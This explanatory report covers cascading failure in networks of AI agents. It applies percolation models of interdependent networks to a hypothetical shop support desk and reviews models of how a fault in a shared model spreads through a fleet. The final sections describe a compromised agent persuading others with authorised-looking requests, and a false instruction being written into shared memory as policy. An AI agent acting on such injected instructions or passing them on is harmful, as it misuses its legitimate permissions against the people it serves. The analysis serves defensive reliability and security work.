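# Cascading failure and restoration order in interdependent networks of AI agents

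## Agents, orchestrators and the services they depend on

An AI agent is a language model with instructions, memory and tools that carries out tasks in a loop. It plans a step, acts, observes what happened and repeats. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026) defines a multi-agent system as two or more agents that can affect each other's actions or knowledge. Many of these systems have an orchestrator, a program or agent that divides the work among the other agents and collects their results. A fault in one part of a system can disable or mislead the next part, which can do the same to another, in a chain called a cascade.

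Large networks of agents are still uncommon. Reid and colleagues, who wrote for the Australian government and consulted banks, insurers, marketplaces and startups, found in mid-2026 that most organisations ran several agents but seldom connected them on purpose. The main exception was coding tools, where an orchestrator often starts worker agents in parallel. The same group had already described the pressure to connect agents more in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025). Their example was an agent processing a new employee, which has to coordinate with one that grants computer access and another that sets up payroll.

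### An ordinary system

A typical, hypothetical example is the support desk of an online shop. Three customer-facing agents deal with orders, refunds and repairs, and a checking agent reads their proposed replies and payments before anything goes out. An orchestrator receives each customer's message, picks an agent for it and collects the result. The desk depends on four services. A model service runs the language model for every agent, and a memory store holds customer histories and case notes. A tool gateway is the only route to the order database and the payment system, and an identity service issues the short-lived credentials that the gateway requires.

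A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked. The orchestrator sends the message to the refunds agent, which calls the model service to plan its next step, reads the customer's history from the memory store, obtains a credential and looks up the order through the gateway. It then drafts a refund and sends it to the checking agent, which calls the same model service and approves the refund. The orchestrator releases the payment. Handling this one complaint involves every component except the orders and repairs agents.

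There are two kinds of links between these components. *The critical effect of dependency groups on the function of networks* (Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin, 2010) gave the distinction its standard form. Connectivity links let components work together as a network, and a component fails through them only when it, or the cluster around it, loses all connection to the rest. Dependency links tie the failure of one component directly to the failure of another. In the paper's financial example, companies that trade with each other have connectivity links, while companies with the same owner have dependency links, because one bankruptcy may leave the owner unable to fund the others.

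| Link at the support desk | Kind | What happens when the second component stops |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator to refunds agent | Connectivity | Refund requests wait or go to another agent |
| Refunds agent to repairs agent | Connectivity | Case notes can still travel through the orchestrator |
| Every agent to the model service | Dependency | All agents stop at once |
| Refunds agent to the tool gateway | Dependency | The agent can talk to customers but cannot refund them |
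| Tool gateway to the identity service | Dependency | The gateway refuses every call |
| Refunds agent to the memory store | Depends on the design | The agent stops, or carries on without the history |

The model service is the hardest of these dependencies to design out. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its Five Eyes partners, defines agentic systems as ones whose agents "fundamentally rely on an AI model" to interpret and reason. Other dependencies are design choices. If the orchestrator releases refunds only after the checking agent approves them, that agent's failure halts refunds. If the orchestrator instead releases them whenever the agent hasn't responded within a minute, refunds continue during a failure but go out unchecked.

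It helps to draw the desk as two layers, one for the agents and their messages and one for the services that run them. Most of the dependency links cross between layers, so the usual diagram of who talks to whom leaves out most of them.

### Four ways to fail

The simplest failure is a stop. The model service returns nothing, every agent notices, and an alarm goes off.

A component can also slow down under load. When the model service answers late, work piles up behind it, and sending that work elsewhere may overload another component. Parshani and colleagues describe earlier models of power lines and internet traffic in which rerouting around one overloaded node overloads the next.

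Gray failure is harder to see because the component still responds and looks healthy after a lasting drop in the quality of its work. For example, a memory store might answer promptly with notes that are three weeks old. A monitor that checks only for an answer would report nothing wrong, and the refunds agent would offer a customer a refund she has already received. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) draws on experience with large cloud systems and traces most major breakdowns there to subtle faults of this sort rather than clean stops. In their account, the key feature of gray failure is that failure detectors may miss a problem that is already affecting applications.

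The last type of failure is the confident error. For example, a refunds agent misreads a price and writes that the customer is owed ten times the right amount, and the checking agent accepts the figure, though nothing has broken in the engineering sense. Reid and colleagues call chains that begin this way "cascading reliability failures", in which the next agent takes one agent's wrong output as valid input. Unlike a gray failure, which is a lasting condition of a component, a confident error may be a single bad answer from a component that is otherwise right.

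A stopped model service disables its dependents through dependency links, whether or not anyone sends a message, but a wrong refund figure spreads through connectivity links and needs them to be working.

### When another link helps

Adding a link can make a system safer or more fragile, depending on how many of its supporting services a component needs at once. The refunds agent needs the model service, the gateway and the identity service. If each works 90% of the time and they fail independently, all three work together only 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Adding a fourth requirement, such as a fraud-scoring service that must approve each refund, lowers this to 66%. If the agent could instead use any one of three model services, under the same assumptions, at least one would be up 99.9% of the time.

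In much larger networks, too, adding layers can weaken or strengthen the whole, depending on how many layers a node needs. Radicchi and Bianconi (2016), in *Redundant interdependencies boost the robustness of multiplex networks*, noted that real systems keep adding layers even though the usual models predict that each one weakens the system, because a node fails if any of its counterparts in other layers fails. They instead counted a node as working if it worked in at least two layers. They illustrated this with 183 American airports, treating the domestic flights of American, Delta and United as three layers. Requiring all three airlines left a smaller connected cluster of airports, whereas requiring any two meant that the third airline made the network more robust, even after the simulation had removed a good share of the airports.

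Some components need several of their supports but not all. Di Muro, Valdez and colleagues (2017), in *Cascading Failures in Interdependent Networks with Multiple Supply-Demand Links and Functionality Thresholds*, gave each node five supports in another network and varied how many it needed. The fewer it needed, the more damage the system survived. When nodes needed three or more of the five, the system was more fragile than one in which every node had a single support. If supports failed independently and each was 90% reliable, a node needing three of five would have enough about 99% of the time, compared with 90% for a node with a single support. But in the model the supports also depend on the nodes they support, so losses in one network spread to the other and back. Shao, Buldyrev and colleagues (2010), in *Cascade of failures in coupled network systems with multiple support-dependent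 relations*, showed that if one support is enough and each node has a very large number of them, the two networks behave as though they were independent.

For the support desk, then, a second model service protects the agents only if they can switch to it in practice, and only against some failures. Running two copies of the same model on separate computers helps a lot if one copy stops, but does little if both misread the refund policy in the same way.

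### Percolation on a single network

Percolation theory describes how many nodes a network can lose before it falls apart, in the simplest case of a single network with connectivity links only. *Network robustness and fragility*, by Callaway, Newman and colleagues, applied it to failing internet routers, airports and power stations. Each node either works or does not. Nodes fail at random until a share p survives, and the network holds together if the survivors still include a giant component, one connected cluster that holds a sizeable share of the network.

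In a network whose links are placed between nodes at random, with an average of k per node, a node reached along one link has on average k further links. If each node survives with probability p, a search outwards from a surviving node finds about pk new survivors for each one already found. When pk is above one, the search can keep growing; when it is below one, the search dies out and only small clusters remain. The percolation threshold is therefore p = 1/k, the value that *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Havlin, Araújo and colleagues, 2010) gives for a single random network. With k = 4, the giant component, the connected cluster that contains a sizeable share of all nodes, vanishes when three quarters of the nodes have been lost.

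The giant component shrinks gradually as nodes fail. Its share S of the original nodes solves the equation S = p(1 − e^(−kS)), where p is the fraction of nodes still working and k is the average number of links per node before any fail. For k = 4, it holds 98% of the nodes when all of them work, about 40% when half have failed, about 9% when 70% have failed, and nothing at 75%. An operator watching that decline would have plenty of warning. By contrast, two networks whose nodes depend on each other can collapse abruptly after a far smaller loss.

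Real networks seldom have such evenly spread links. Callaway and colleagues calculated a threshold of 0.17 for a network with a few very well-connected hubs, roughly like the internet of the time, so random failure would have to remove more than 80% of the nodes to destroy the giant component. Targeting the hubs required removing very few nodes. In one of their cases, removing the best-connected 1% was enough. The support desk is closer to this kind of network, because nearly all of its messages pass through the orchestrator.

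None of these calculations involved AI agents, and two cautions apply to using them for agents. First, the threshold is a property of very large networks. A population of several thousand agents might have one, but a desk with nine components does not in any useful sense. Second, and more important, percolation concerns connection, and Artime, Grassia and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness and resilience of complex networks*, call global connection only a "bare-bones requirement" for a system to function. Every agent in a fully connected network can still be wrong, and the links that keep work moving after a failure will also spread confident errors. The same mathematics describes epidemics. Callaway and colleagues note that the threshold at which a distribution network becomes connected on a large scale is, in a model of disease, the threshold at which an outbreak becomes an epidemic.

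### From power grids to agents

Network scientists and grid engineers had worked out most of this long before language-model agents existed. The percolation work of around 2000 dealt with single networks. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2009) observed that this was true of almost all research of the previous decade, and offered a general model of networks that depend on each other. Havlin and colleagues connect this work to the blackout of 28 September 2003 in Italy, where power stations and the communication network that controlled them depended on each other.

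The idea entered the discussion of AI risk mainly through *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation. The report lists network effects among seven risk factors and cites the interdependent-network research in warning that errors tolerable in one system may compound across many. Hammond and colleagues argue that replacing people with agents makes networks larger, because software is easy to copy, and also faster and more densely connected. They also warn of common shocks. If most agents run on a handful of similar models, one flaw can affect them all without passing from agent to agent. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) makes a similar argument about small defects in widely used models. Both works reason largely by analogy here, although Hammond and colleagues did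 run a small test in which repeated AI rewriting eroded the facts in news articles.

Reid and colleagues are more specific about what makes a team of agents prone to cascades. They name three conditions.

A free-text handoff between agents can leave out details that the receiving agent then guesses. In one example, a contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference, and the chatbot passes the request to a booking agent as a sentence that omits the departure city and class of travel. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. A form would have prevented the mistake, because the box for the departure airport would have been empty.

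Agents may also depend on a shared model, which gives them the same blind spots and so makes them bad at catching each other's mistakes. The report cites an evaluation of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues, which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. This is a problem for a checking agent that runs on the same model as the agent it checks.

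The remaining condition is that nobody checks the work against the overall task. Each agent at the support desk may do its own part correctly while nobody checks whether the customer with the cracked kettle got what she was owed.

The paper presents these three as a selection weighted by current evidence and does not estimate how much each adds to the danger. All three involve wrong output that passes as valid, which percolation leaves out because it deals with components that stop.

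Anyone who runs a system of interdependent AI agents needs to know what makes it fragile, when a degraded part should stop, and what to restore first after a large failure. The fragility could come from the number of links, the kind of links, or the few services that everything shares. A refunds agent working from stale notes may do more harm than one that has stopped, but stopping it sends its customers to agents that may already be busy. Restoration order matters because some services depend on others. At the support desk, the gateway is useless until the identity service is running. If the engineers also need the identity service to log in and repair it, they face a small version of what grid operators call a black start, which means restarting a grid with no outside electricity.

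## Percolation models of networks that depend on each other

When the nodes of two random networks with four links per node depend on each other, the networks hold together until about 39% of the nodes have failed, then collapse all at once. A single such network holds together until about 75% have failed. Sergey Buldyrev and four colleagues published the model behind this result in 2010, with power stations and the computers that control them in mind. Most later work on interdependent networks starts from this model, including much of the work that disputes it.

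### How the damage travels

The model has two layers, A and B, with the same number of nodes. Nodes within each layer are linked at random, with an average of k links per node, and the two layers have different links. Every node in A has one partner in B, and neither works without the other. The layers could represent a very large fleet of agents and the servers they run on, with one agent per server. The agents pass work to one another, and the servers have a separate network for storage and control.

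In the model of Havlin and colleagues, nodes in A fail at random until a share p survives, and the partners of the failed nodes in B fail with them. The loss breaks A into one large cluster, called the giant component, and many small ones. The model counts every node outside the giant component as failed, and these new failures take their partners in B with them. B then breaks up in different places from A because its links are different. Nodes outside B's giant component fail, their partners in A follow, and the damage goes back and forth until a round passes with no new failures. The remaining nodes form the mutual giant component, which is connected in both layers and is the only part that the model counts as working.

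Because the two layers' links are independent, the damage that arrives from A is random with respect to B's links. Each round is therefore an ordinary single-network problem with a smaller surviving share, which makes the cascade easy to calculate. The table shows the cascade for k = 4 and two initial losses only five percentage points apart.

| Round | Still working after a 35% loss | Still working after a 40% loss |
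|---|---|---|
| Start | 65% | 60% |
| 1 (A breaks up) | 59% | 53% |
| 2 (B breaks up) | 51% | 43% |
| 3 | 48% | 39% |
| 5 | 47% | 34% |
| 10 | 46% | 27% |
| 13 | 46% | 18% |
| 14 | 46% | 11% |
| 15 | 46% | 0% |

The smaller loss settles at 46%. The larger one seems to be settling too, as each round from the sixth to the eleventh adds less than two percentage points, but then it speeds up until everything has failed. Close to the threshold, this plateau is longer in larger networks. An operator could easily mistake it for the end of the cascade. The review *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (Valdez, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2020) points out that the plateau is also the best time to act, because a small effort then might stop the cascade. Repair during the cascade can halt it if enough failed nodes recover, according to *Recovery of Interdependent Networks* (Di Muro, La Rocca and colleagues,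 2016).

### Why the end is abrupt

The final state has a short formula, and there is no need to follow the rounds to find it. Son, Bizhani and colleagues (2011), in *Percolation Theory on Interdependent Networks Based on Epidemic Spreading*, derived it by asking only which nodes can belong to the mutual giant component once everything has stopped. Let P be that component's share of all nodes. A node belongs if it survived the initial failure, which has probability p, and if it has at least one link in A and its partner at least one link in B to other members. Any given link leads to a member with probability P, so a node with k links on average has no such link with probability e^(−kP). Multiplying the three conditions gives

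P = p(1 − e^(−kP))².

The equation for P contains the factor 1 − e^(−kP) twice, whereas the equation for a single network contains it once, and the second factor makes the collapse sudden. With y = kP, the equation becomes pk = y/(1 − e^(−y))². For positive y, the right-hand side has a minimum of 2.4554, at y = 1.2564. If pk is smaller than that, the only solution is P = 0. The threshold is therefore p = 2.4554/k, and just above it the mutual giant component still holds a share 1.2564/k of the nodes. For a single network, the right-hand side is y/(1 − e^(−y)), which approaches its lowest value, 1, as y goes to 0, so the giant component shrinks gradually to nothing as the network approaches its threshold.

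For k = 4, the coupled threshold is p = 0.614. At this threshold, 39% of the nodes have failed, the mutual giant component holds 31%, and losing one more node can reduce it to zero. A single network with the same damage would have 54% of its nodes in its giant component. Even with no initial damage, two fully dependent layers need about 2.46 links per node to have a mutual giant component, whereas a single network needs one.

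In this model, hubs protect a single network from random failure but make a coupled system more vulnerable to it. Each hub in a coupled system has a partner picked at random, which probably has few links, and the hub fails when that partner drops out of its own layer. Also, if the average number of links stays fixed, giving hubs more links leaves more nodes with only one or two, and these are the easiest to cut off. Havlin and colleagues compared several kinds of network with an average of four links per node and found that a smaller loss destroyed the coupled pair when the spread of link numbers was broader. An orchestrator is a hub of this kind, since it may exchange messages with every agent in a fleet but run on one ordinary server.

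### What softens the collapse

One remedy is to let some nodes function without a partner. In 2010, Roni Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin studied layers in which only a share q of the nodes, called the coupling strength, depends on the other layer. A server with emergency power, for example, falls outside that share. In their simulations, strongly coupled layers still collapsed abruptly, but Havlin and colleagues report that weakly coupled layers declined gradually, like a single network.

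Son and colleagues also express this in a single equation. When links fail at random and an average of k remain per node, the surviving share P satisfies P = (1 − e^(−kP))(1 − qe^(−kP)). The collapse changes from gradual to abrupt at q = 1/3. The following values are for layers that start with four links per node.

| Share of nodes with a partner | Links lost at the threshold | Surviving component just before |
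|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | Shrinks to nothing |
| One third | 63% | Shrinks to nothing |
| One half | 54% | 25% of nodes |
| All | 39% | 51% of nodes |

Valdez and colleagues report that making the best-connected nodes independent protects the system much better than doing the same for an equal number of randomly chosen nodes. In a fleet of agents, this would be a reason to back up the orchestrator's server first.

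Extra supports also help, but the arrangement of the dependencies matters a great deal. In the basic model partners come in closed pairs, so agent 1 needs server 1 and server 1 needs agent 1. In *Percolation of a general network of networks*, Gao, Buldyrev and colleagues (2013) also analysed the case where the pairs are not closed, so that agent 1 needs server 1, server 1 needs agent 2, agent 2 needs server 2, and so on. If every node has one such support, the failure of a single node brings down both layers, however many links they have. Long chains like this are easy to create by accident in software, for example when a server needs a maintenance agent that runs on another server. Alternative supports quickly reduce this fragility. According to the paper's equation for nodes with several supports, if k = 4 and each node has two randomly chosen supports, either of which is enough, each layer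 can lose about 23% of its nodes before the collapse. With three supports per node, each layer can lose 36%.

A node may also lose only some of its links when its partner fails. The more links it keeps, the closer each layer comes to failing gradually and independently. For example, the refunds agent at the support desk might lose the tool gateway but still answer questions about refund policy.

The distance between partner nodes also affects how networks fail. Gross, Bonamassa and Havlin (2023), in *Dynamics of cascades in spatial interdependent networks*, describe two square grids in which each node links only to its immediate neighbours and has a partner in the other grid at most r steps away. When r is zero, the two grids fail identically, like a single grid, with a threshold at a loss of about 41% of nodes. As r grows, less damage is needed to reach the threshold, but the grids still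 decline gradually until r is about eight. Beyond that, a hole opens at random and spreads until nothing is left. In part of this range, deliberately making a hole of a certain size anywhere destroys the whole system, and the size needed does not grow with the system. Valdez and colleagues add that if partners can be any distance apart, two such grids collapse abruptly at any coupling strength above zero, so the safe third found in random networks does not apply to them.

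### More than two layers

With n layers and one partner in each, a node must have a link to the surviving component in every layer, so the bracket appears n times: P = p(1 − e^(−kP))^n. Solving for the threshold as before, again with four links per node in each layer, gives the following.

| Layers | Nodes lost at the threshold | Surviving component just before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | Shrinks to nothing |
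| 2 | 39% | 31% |
| 3 | 23% | 48% |
| 4 | 12% | 58% |
| 5 | 4% | 67% |
| 6 | No mutual giant component even undamaged | – |

Each added layer reduces the damage the system can take before it collapses and makes the collapse larger. With five layers, losing one node in 23 is enough to set off a cascade that disables two thirds of the system. According to Valdez and colleagues, if nodes are matched one to one across all layers, the layers can depend on each other in a chain, a star or a ring without changing the result, because each set of matched nodes works or fails as a unit.

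Gao and colleagues studied partially coupled systems in which each layer depends on the same number m of other layers, with coupling strength q between each dependent pair. The outcome depends on m and q but not on the total number of layers, so a system with many layers isn't necessarily fragile if each depends on few others. The system declines gradually when coupling is weak and abruptly when it is stronger. Above a certain coupling strength, the system has no stable state, and a single failure destroys it.

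### Models in which coupling helps

Son, Grassberger and Paczuski (2011) raised the first serious objection within a year or so, in *Are Percolation Transitions always Sharpened by Making Networks Interdependent?* They confirmed the abrupt collapse for random networks with a faster algorithm. They then removed some links at random from grids in two and three dimensions, coupled the grids, and found a gradual decline, even gentler near the threshold than that of a single grid. They concluded that the outcome depends on how the networks are laid out, and suggested that real networks, which often connect places near each other, might behave more like grids. Later work on dependency range largely explains the difference. Their grids had partners at the same position, which corresponds to r = 0, where Gross and colleagues also describe a gradual decline. With two coupled grids, the abrupt collapse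 appears only once some links reach well beyond the nearest neighbours. Agents that can message or call anything in a data centre probably have such links.

Another criticism of the basic model is that the links between networks carry only failure. In *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011) let these links carry load. They used the sandpile model, in which grains of sand fall on random nodes and any node with more than it can hold passes its sand to its neighbours, which may then overflow too. They ran the model on two networks of 2,000 nodes each, giving every node a link to the other network with a certain probability.

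As the probability of links between the two networks rose from 0.001 to about 0.075, the chance of a cascade that toppled more than half of one network fell by about 70%, because the other network absorbed excess load. Adding more links beyond that point made large cascades more common again. The links opened more paths for load to arrive from the other network, and each one raised the capacity of the nodes at its ends, so the system held more load that could spill. The benefit also applied only to individual networks. Across the two networks combined, the largest cascades grew as links were added, and small cascades became more frequent. The same pattern appeared on the maps of two real power grids in the south-eastern United States, which had 439 and 504 nodes and eight links between them.

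This doesn't refute the percolation result, because the links between these networks are connectivity links, not dependency links. When a node in one sandpile topples, no particular node in the other has to fail. For agents, the nearest equivalent is two teams that take each other's overflow. Sharing work this way could help one team through a busy hour, but it could also bring both down together.

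Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014) challenged the power-grid example in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, arguing that real grids do not fail by losing their connection to a giant component. When a line fails, its current moves to other lines, which may overload hundreds of miles away. A communication network also helps during such a cascade by letting a control centre see the overloads and cut demand before more lines fail. The team took a model of the Polish grid with 2,383 nodes, gave it a communication network of similar shape, and let 5% of the nodes fail at random. They then varied the share of grid nodes linked to the communication network, under four sets of rules.

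| Rule for the coupled system | Effect of more coupling |
|---|---|
| Percolation, as in the 2010 model | Harmful; no coupling is best |
| Communication has reliable batteries and never fails | Helpful; full coupling is best |
| Communication nodes may fail where the grid sheds load | Helpful; full coupling is best |
| Communication may fail, and its failure at once stops the generators and loads at that node | Harmful |

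Korkali and colleagues regard the last rule as extreme, because engineers design grids to avoid it. The third row is the most informative, because coupling still helps even though the grid can damage the communication network and that damage leaves parts of the grid without control. Coupling helps in this case because a node that loses its control link keeps its power. In the published version of the paper, Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2017) concluded that networks with complementary abilities gain from a connection "if modes of internetwork failure propagation are constrained".

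The case against the percolation model is strong for power grids. In *Mitigating Cascading Failures in Interdependent Power Grids and Communication Networks*, Parandehgheibi, Modiano and Hay (2014) also found it essential to include the power flow equations, though in their model the dependencies did cause cascades between the two networks. Valdez and colleagues concede much of this, describing the physics models as simplified pictures of mechanisms that might occur and leaving precise predictions about particular systems to engineering.

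The orchestrator of a fleet is much like the control centre. An agent's link to it may be a dependency if the agent stops whenever the orchestrator does, or an aid if the agent can finish its current work alone and uses the orchestrator only to find out that another agent is overloaded. The two kinds of link would have opposite effects, even if a diagram showed them the same way.

### The Italian blackout as evidence

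Nearly every paper in this field mentions the blackout of 28 September 2003 in Italy. In the usual account, a power station fails, the computers it powers go down, other stations lose their control signals and shut down, and failures spread back and forth between the two networks until the country loses power. Havlin and colleagues show this on a map, where one station's failure takes down four communication servers. Three more servers lose contact with the rest, and the stations that relied on these shut down in turn, until more than half the system has failed.

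That map shows a simulation that uses the real positions of Italy's power stations and servers but assumes that each server depended on the nearest station. The model also generated the sequence of failures. Son and colleagues hedged when they retold the story, writing that the event was "possibly triggered" by one node and that some communication nodes "presumably" failed.

In a 2020 review, Valdez and colleagues, two of whom had co-written the 2010 paper, write that the model can't be applied directly to a power grid and its control system, and that the 2010 paper mentioned this pair "as an illustration only". A power station can work without belonging to one nationwide cluster. Operators sometimes split a grid into separate islands on purpose, which can stop a cascade, whereas the model would count every island but the largest as failed. The review still describes the Italian blackout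 as a case in which grid and communication failures made each other worse. That is a reasonable claim about the event, but it does not support the model's threshold or sudden jump, so the blackout is not proof that coupled agents will collapse at 39%.

### A test in the laboratory

Researchers cannot repeatedly break a country's infrastructure to find the threshold, and Gross and colleagues acknowledge that the theory "could not be proved" on such systems. In *Interdependent Superconducting Networks*, Bonamassa, Gross and colleagues (2022) built a laboratory version by stacking two thin films of a superconductor, a material that carries current without resistance when cold enough. They separated the films with a layer that blocked electricity but let heat through.

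Each film behaves like a network of tiny junctions, some of which lose their superconductivity sooner than others. On its own, each film changed gradually from superconducting to normal as it warmed and retraced the same path as it cooled. When strong currents ran through both films at once, the two switched together and abruptly. Failures spread between the films much as they do in the percolation models. A junction that turns normal gives off heat, which warms the junction opposite it in the other film. If that one also turns normal, the current in its film shifts to other junctions, some of these fail, and their heat warms junctions in the first film. Near the switching point, the researchers' computer model of the films also showed the long plateau before the final collapse.

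To become superconducting again, the coupled films had to cool well below the temperature at which they had failed, because heat from the normal junctions in each film kept the other from recovering. A coupled system may therefore need much better conditions to restart than to keep running.

The experiment shows that the mechanism is real and that mutual dependence can by itself turn a gradual failure into a sudden one. It provides less evidence about which other systems share the mechanism. Even for superconductors, the borrowed theory has needed correction. In the simple geometric models, longer-range dependencies make a system less stable. However, *The role of dependency range in thermally coupled superconducting networks* (Yadid, Gross and colleagues, 2026) used a model calibrated against experiments and found that long-range coupling can make the superconducting state more stable, because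 heat that spreads further also becomes weaker at each point. The 2010 model includes only long-range dependencies at full strength, not weak dependencies shared among many components.

### How well the models fit agents

None of these works studied AI agents, and a fleet of agents differs from the model in several ways.

An agent's dependencies often have alternatives. An agent that can call either of two model services needs only one of them to work, so the equation for exclusive partners overstates the danger and the equation for several supports is closer. But both equations assume that supports fail independently and are spread evenly among agents. At the support desk, every agent depends on the same model service. If that service fails, all the agents fail at once, and there is no cascade for the theory to describe.

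The rule that only the largest cluster works is also doubtful, because three agents cut off from the rest of a fleet may still serve customers well. Valdez and colleagues report that the abrupt collapse depends on this rule. If smaller clusters above a minimum size can also survive, and that minimum is small enough, the decline is gradual even though the layers depend on each other. The first thing to find out about a given fleet is therefore what an agent can still do alone.

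Network size is a harder problem because the equations are exact only for infinitely large networks, and random variation shrinks slowly, in proportion to one over the square root of the number of nodes. Havlin and colleagues simulated layers with 128,000 nodes and found that, just below the threshold, some runs kept a mutual giant component while others fell apart. In a fleet of 25 agents that each have a 61% chance of surviving an initial shock, the share that survives will typically vary by about ten percentage points either way, which is enough to hide any threshold.

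*Robustness of 'small' networks* (Jiang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) tested single networks of this size. For ten nodes, theory predicts a clear threshold as links become more likely, but the average over 100 simulated networks rose smoothly without one. For networks of 20 nodes with an average of about two links each, theory predicts that the giant component vanishes once nine nodes are removed. In the simulations, the largest cluster's share of the remaining nodes fell and then rose again, because the last remaining node always makes up 100% of its network. The paper gives exact formulas for small random networks, but not for coupled ones.

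A small system can also be checked exhaustively. The support desk has nine components, each either working or not, so a short program can check what the desk can do in all 512 combinations. With 50 nodes there are about 10^15 combinations, so a fleet of 50 agents is too large to check this way but still too small for the thresholds in the tables above. To predict how a particular network will react to failures, Artime and colleagues suggest methods that use its actual map of links and not just the distribution of links per node.

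Finally, networks of agents can rewire during a cascade, whereas a node in the 2010 model can only lose the links and partner it started with. An orchestrator that notices a dead agent sends its work to another within seconds, and a program can start a replacement on a different server. These new links can stop a cascade that would continue in the model, but they can also overload the agents that receive the extra work. Valdez and colleagues identify the role of order as the main difference between percolation and overload models. In percolation, the same initial failures always lead to the same final state, but in an overload model, where load moves between components, the result also depends on which one fails first.

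## Models of how one fault reaches many agents

In the percolation models, a node fails because it loses its partner or its connection to the rest of the network. A wrong refund figure can reach many agents without any such loss, either because one working agent passes it to another in an ordinary message or because all the agents run on the same AI model and make the same mistake. Several mathematical models built for AI agents describe these two routes. The most detailed ones date from July and August 2026, and nearly all of their numbers are assumptions chosen to illustrate the mathematics rather than measurements of real fleets.

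### A fault in the shared model

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, apply ideas from bank supervision to fleets of agents. Both work in the US Federal Reserve system, though the monograph is preliminary and gives only their own views. A bank with thousands of borrowers can expect individual defaults to average out, but a recession hits many borrowers at once, and lending to more borrowers does not reduce that risk.

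In one model, each agent does a little harm through its own mistakes, and occasionally a common shock harms every agent's work at once. The shock could be a bad update to the AI model the agents share, or a malicious prompt that works on every copy of it. Suppose an agent's own mistakes cause 0.15 units of harm per episode on average, and in 3% of episodes a common shock adds one unit for every agent. The average harm per agent is then 0.18 units per episode.

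Nagaraj and Lee focus on the bad episodes by calculating the expected shortfall, here the average cost over the worst 5% of episodes. In a very large fleet, the agents' own mistakes average out to a cost of 0.15 in every episode. The worst 5% therefore consists of the 3% of episodes with a shock, each with a cost of 1.15, and another 2% with a cost of 0.15. These average 0.75, and adding more agents cannot lower that figure. A simulation with 2,048 agents gave 0.752. Without the common shock, the expected shortfall would fall towards 0.15 as the fleet grew.

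In general, the limit for a large fleet is Mp/(1 − t) + m, which does not depend on the number of agents. Here M is the size of the shock, p is its probability, m is the average loss from an agent's own mistakes, and t is the share of episodes outside the bad tail (0.95 in the example). The formula holds as long as p is at most 1 − t.

A fault can reach many agents even if they never communicate. One of the monograph's hypothetical fleets consists of hospital triage assistants that have no contact with each other but all run on one clinical model. The main danger to this fleet is an update that makes every assistant worse at once. Cutting communication links would not prevent that, but running some of the assistants on another model would help, as would giving each update to a small part of the fleet first. A second model would help less if it shared the first one's blind spots, as the evaluation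 by Kim and colleagues suggests many models do.

A larger fleet can be worse off if the shock is a deliberate attack, because the shared model becomes a more valuable target as more agents run on it. When Nagaraj and Lee let an attacker choose how much effort to make, the expected shortfall rose with the number of agents until it levelled off at the full loss from a shock.

### Faults that pass from agent to agent

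The monograph models faults that spread between agents using a fleet whose agents are linked at random through shared tools, files and credentials. Let b be the average number of other agents to which one affected agent passes the fault early on. An agent with 16 contacts and a 5% chance of passing the fault to each has b = 0.8.

When b is below one, an outbreak stays small however large the fleet is. At 0.8 it affects five agents on average, including the first, because 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5. When b is above one, an outbreak can reach a share S of the whole fleet, where

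S = 1 − e^(−bS).

This is the earlier equation for the giant component of a single undamaged random network, with b in place of k. Here e^(−bS) is the chance that an agent never receives the fault, and the giant component is the part of the network that the fault reaches, rather than the part that still works, as it was in the percolation models.

S is also the chance that a fault starting at a random agent spreads widely instead of dying out after a few agents. At b = 2, for example, S is 80%, so a single fault has an 80% chance of reaching 80% of the fleet. In simulations with 4,000 agents, Nagaraj and Lee found outbreak sizes within about half a percentage point of the formula's predictions on average.

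A fleet below the threshold may still be close to it. At b = 0.8, it reaches the threshold if each contact becomes 25% more likely to pass the fault on. A new model version that accepts other agents' output slightly more readily could cause that increase, even if the links between agents stay the same.

Contagion also reduces the protection from a staged rollout. If a bad update goes to 1% of the agents and its effects can spread to others, the monograph's equation for an outbreak with many starting points gives a final affected share of about 4.5% at b = 0.8 and about 35% at b = 1.2. Engineers who test an update on a few agents therefore also need to watch the agents that work with those few.

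Jenkins, in *Critical Mass*, takes a similar approach to corrupted behaviour that spreads through networks of trust, and proposes remedies modelled on vaccination.

### Persuasion as a second layer

Two agents that share no tools or credentials may still exchange messages. An attacker who controls one agent can use it to send the other a request worded to look authorised. The receiving agent has no technical fault, but it accepts the request as authorised and acts on it with its own legitimate permissions.

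Nagaraj and Lee treat these persuasive messages as a second layer and count the average number of agents reached through it separately. In their main example, an affected agent reaches an average of 0.8 others through technical links and 0.4 through persuasion. Neither layer alone would cause a large outbreak, but together they give b = 1.2, which is enough for an outbreak across a large part of the fleet.

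| Reached through technical links | Reached through messages | Total | Share of the fleet in a large outbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | No large outbreak |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 | No large outbreak |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 31% |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 64% |

An operator who had tested only the technical layer would have measured 0.8 and considered the fleet safe in every row.

The two numbers can be added only if an agent affected by either route spreads the fault by both. If a persuaded agent can repeat the request but cannot pass on the technical compromise, the larger number determines whether the fleet crosses the threshold, and the fleet in the example stays below it. One compromised agent would then lead to about eight affected agents on average, compared with five through technical links alone.

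Nagaraj and Lee think that adding the numbers is usually right where agents share a workspace, because the harmful action is often writing something that other agents read. At the support desk, a refunds agent that accepted a false instruction might record it as company policy in the memory store, where the repairs agent would find it. This is plausible, but they have no measurements to support it, and whether the example is dangerous or safe depends on whether adding is right.

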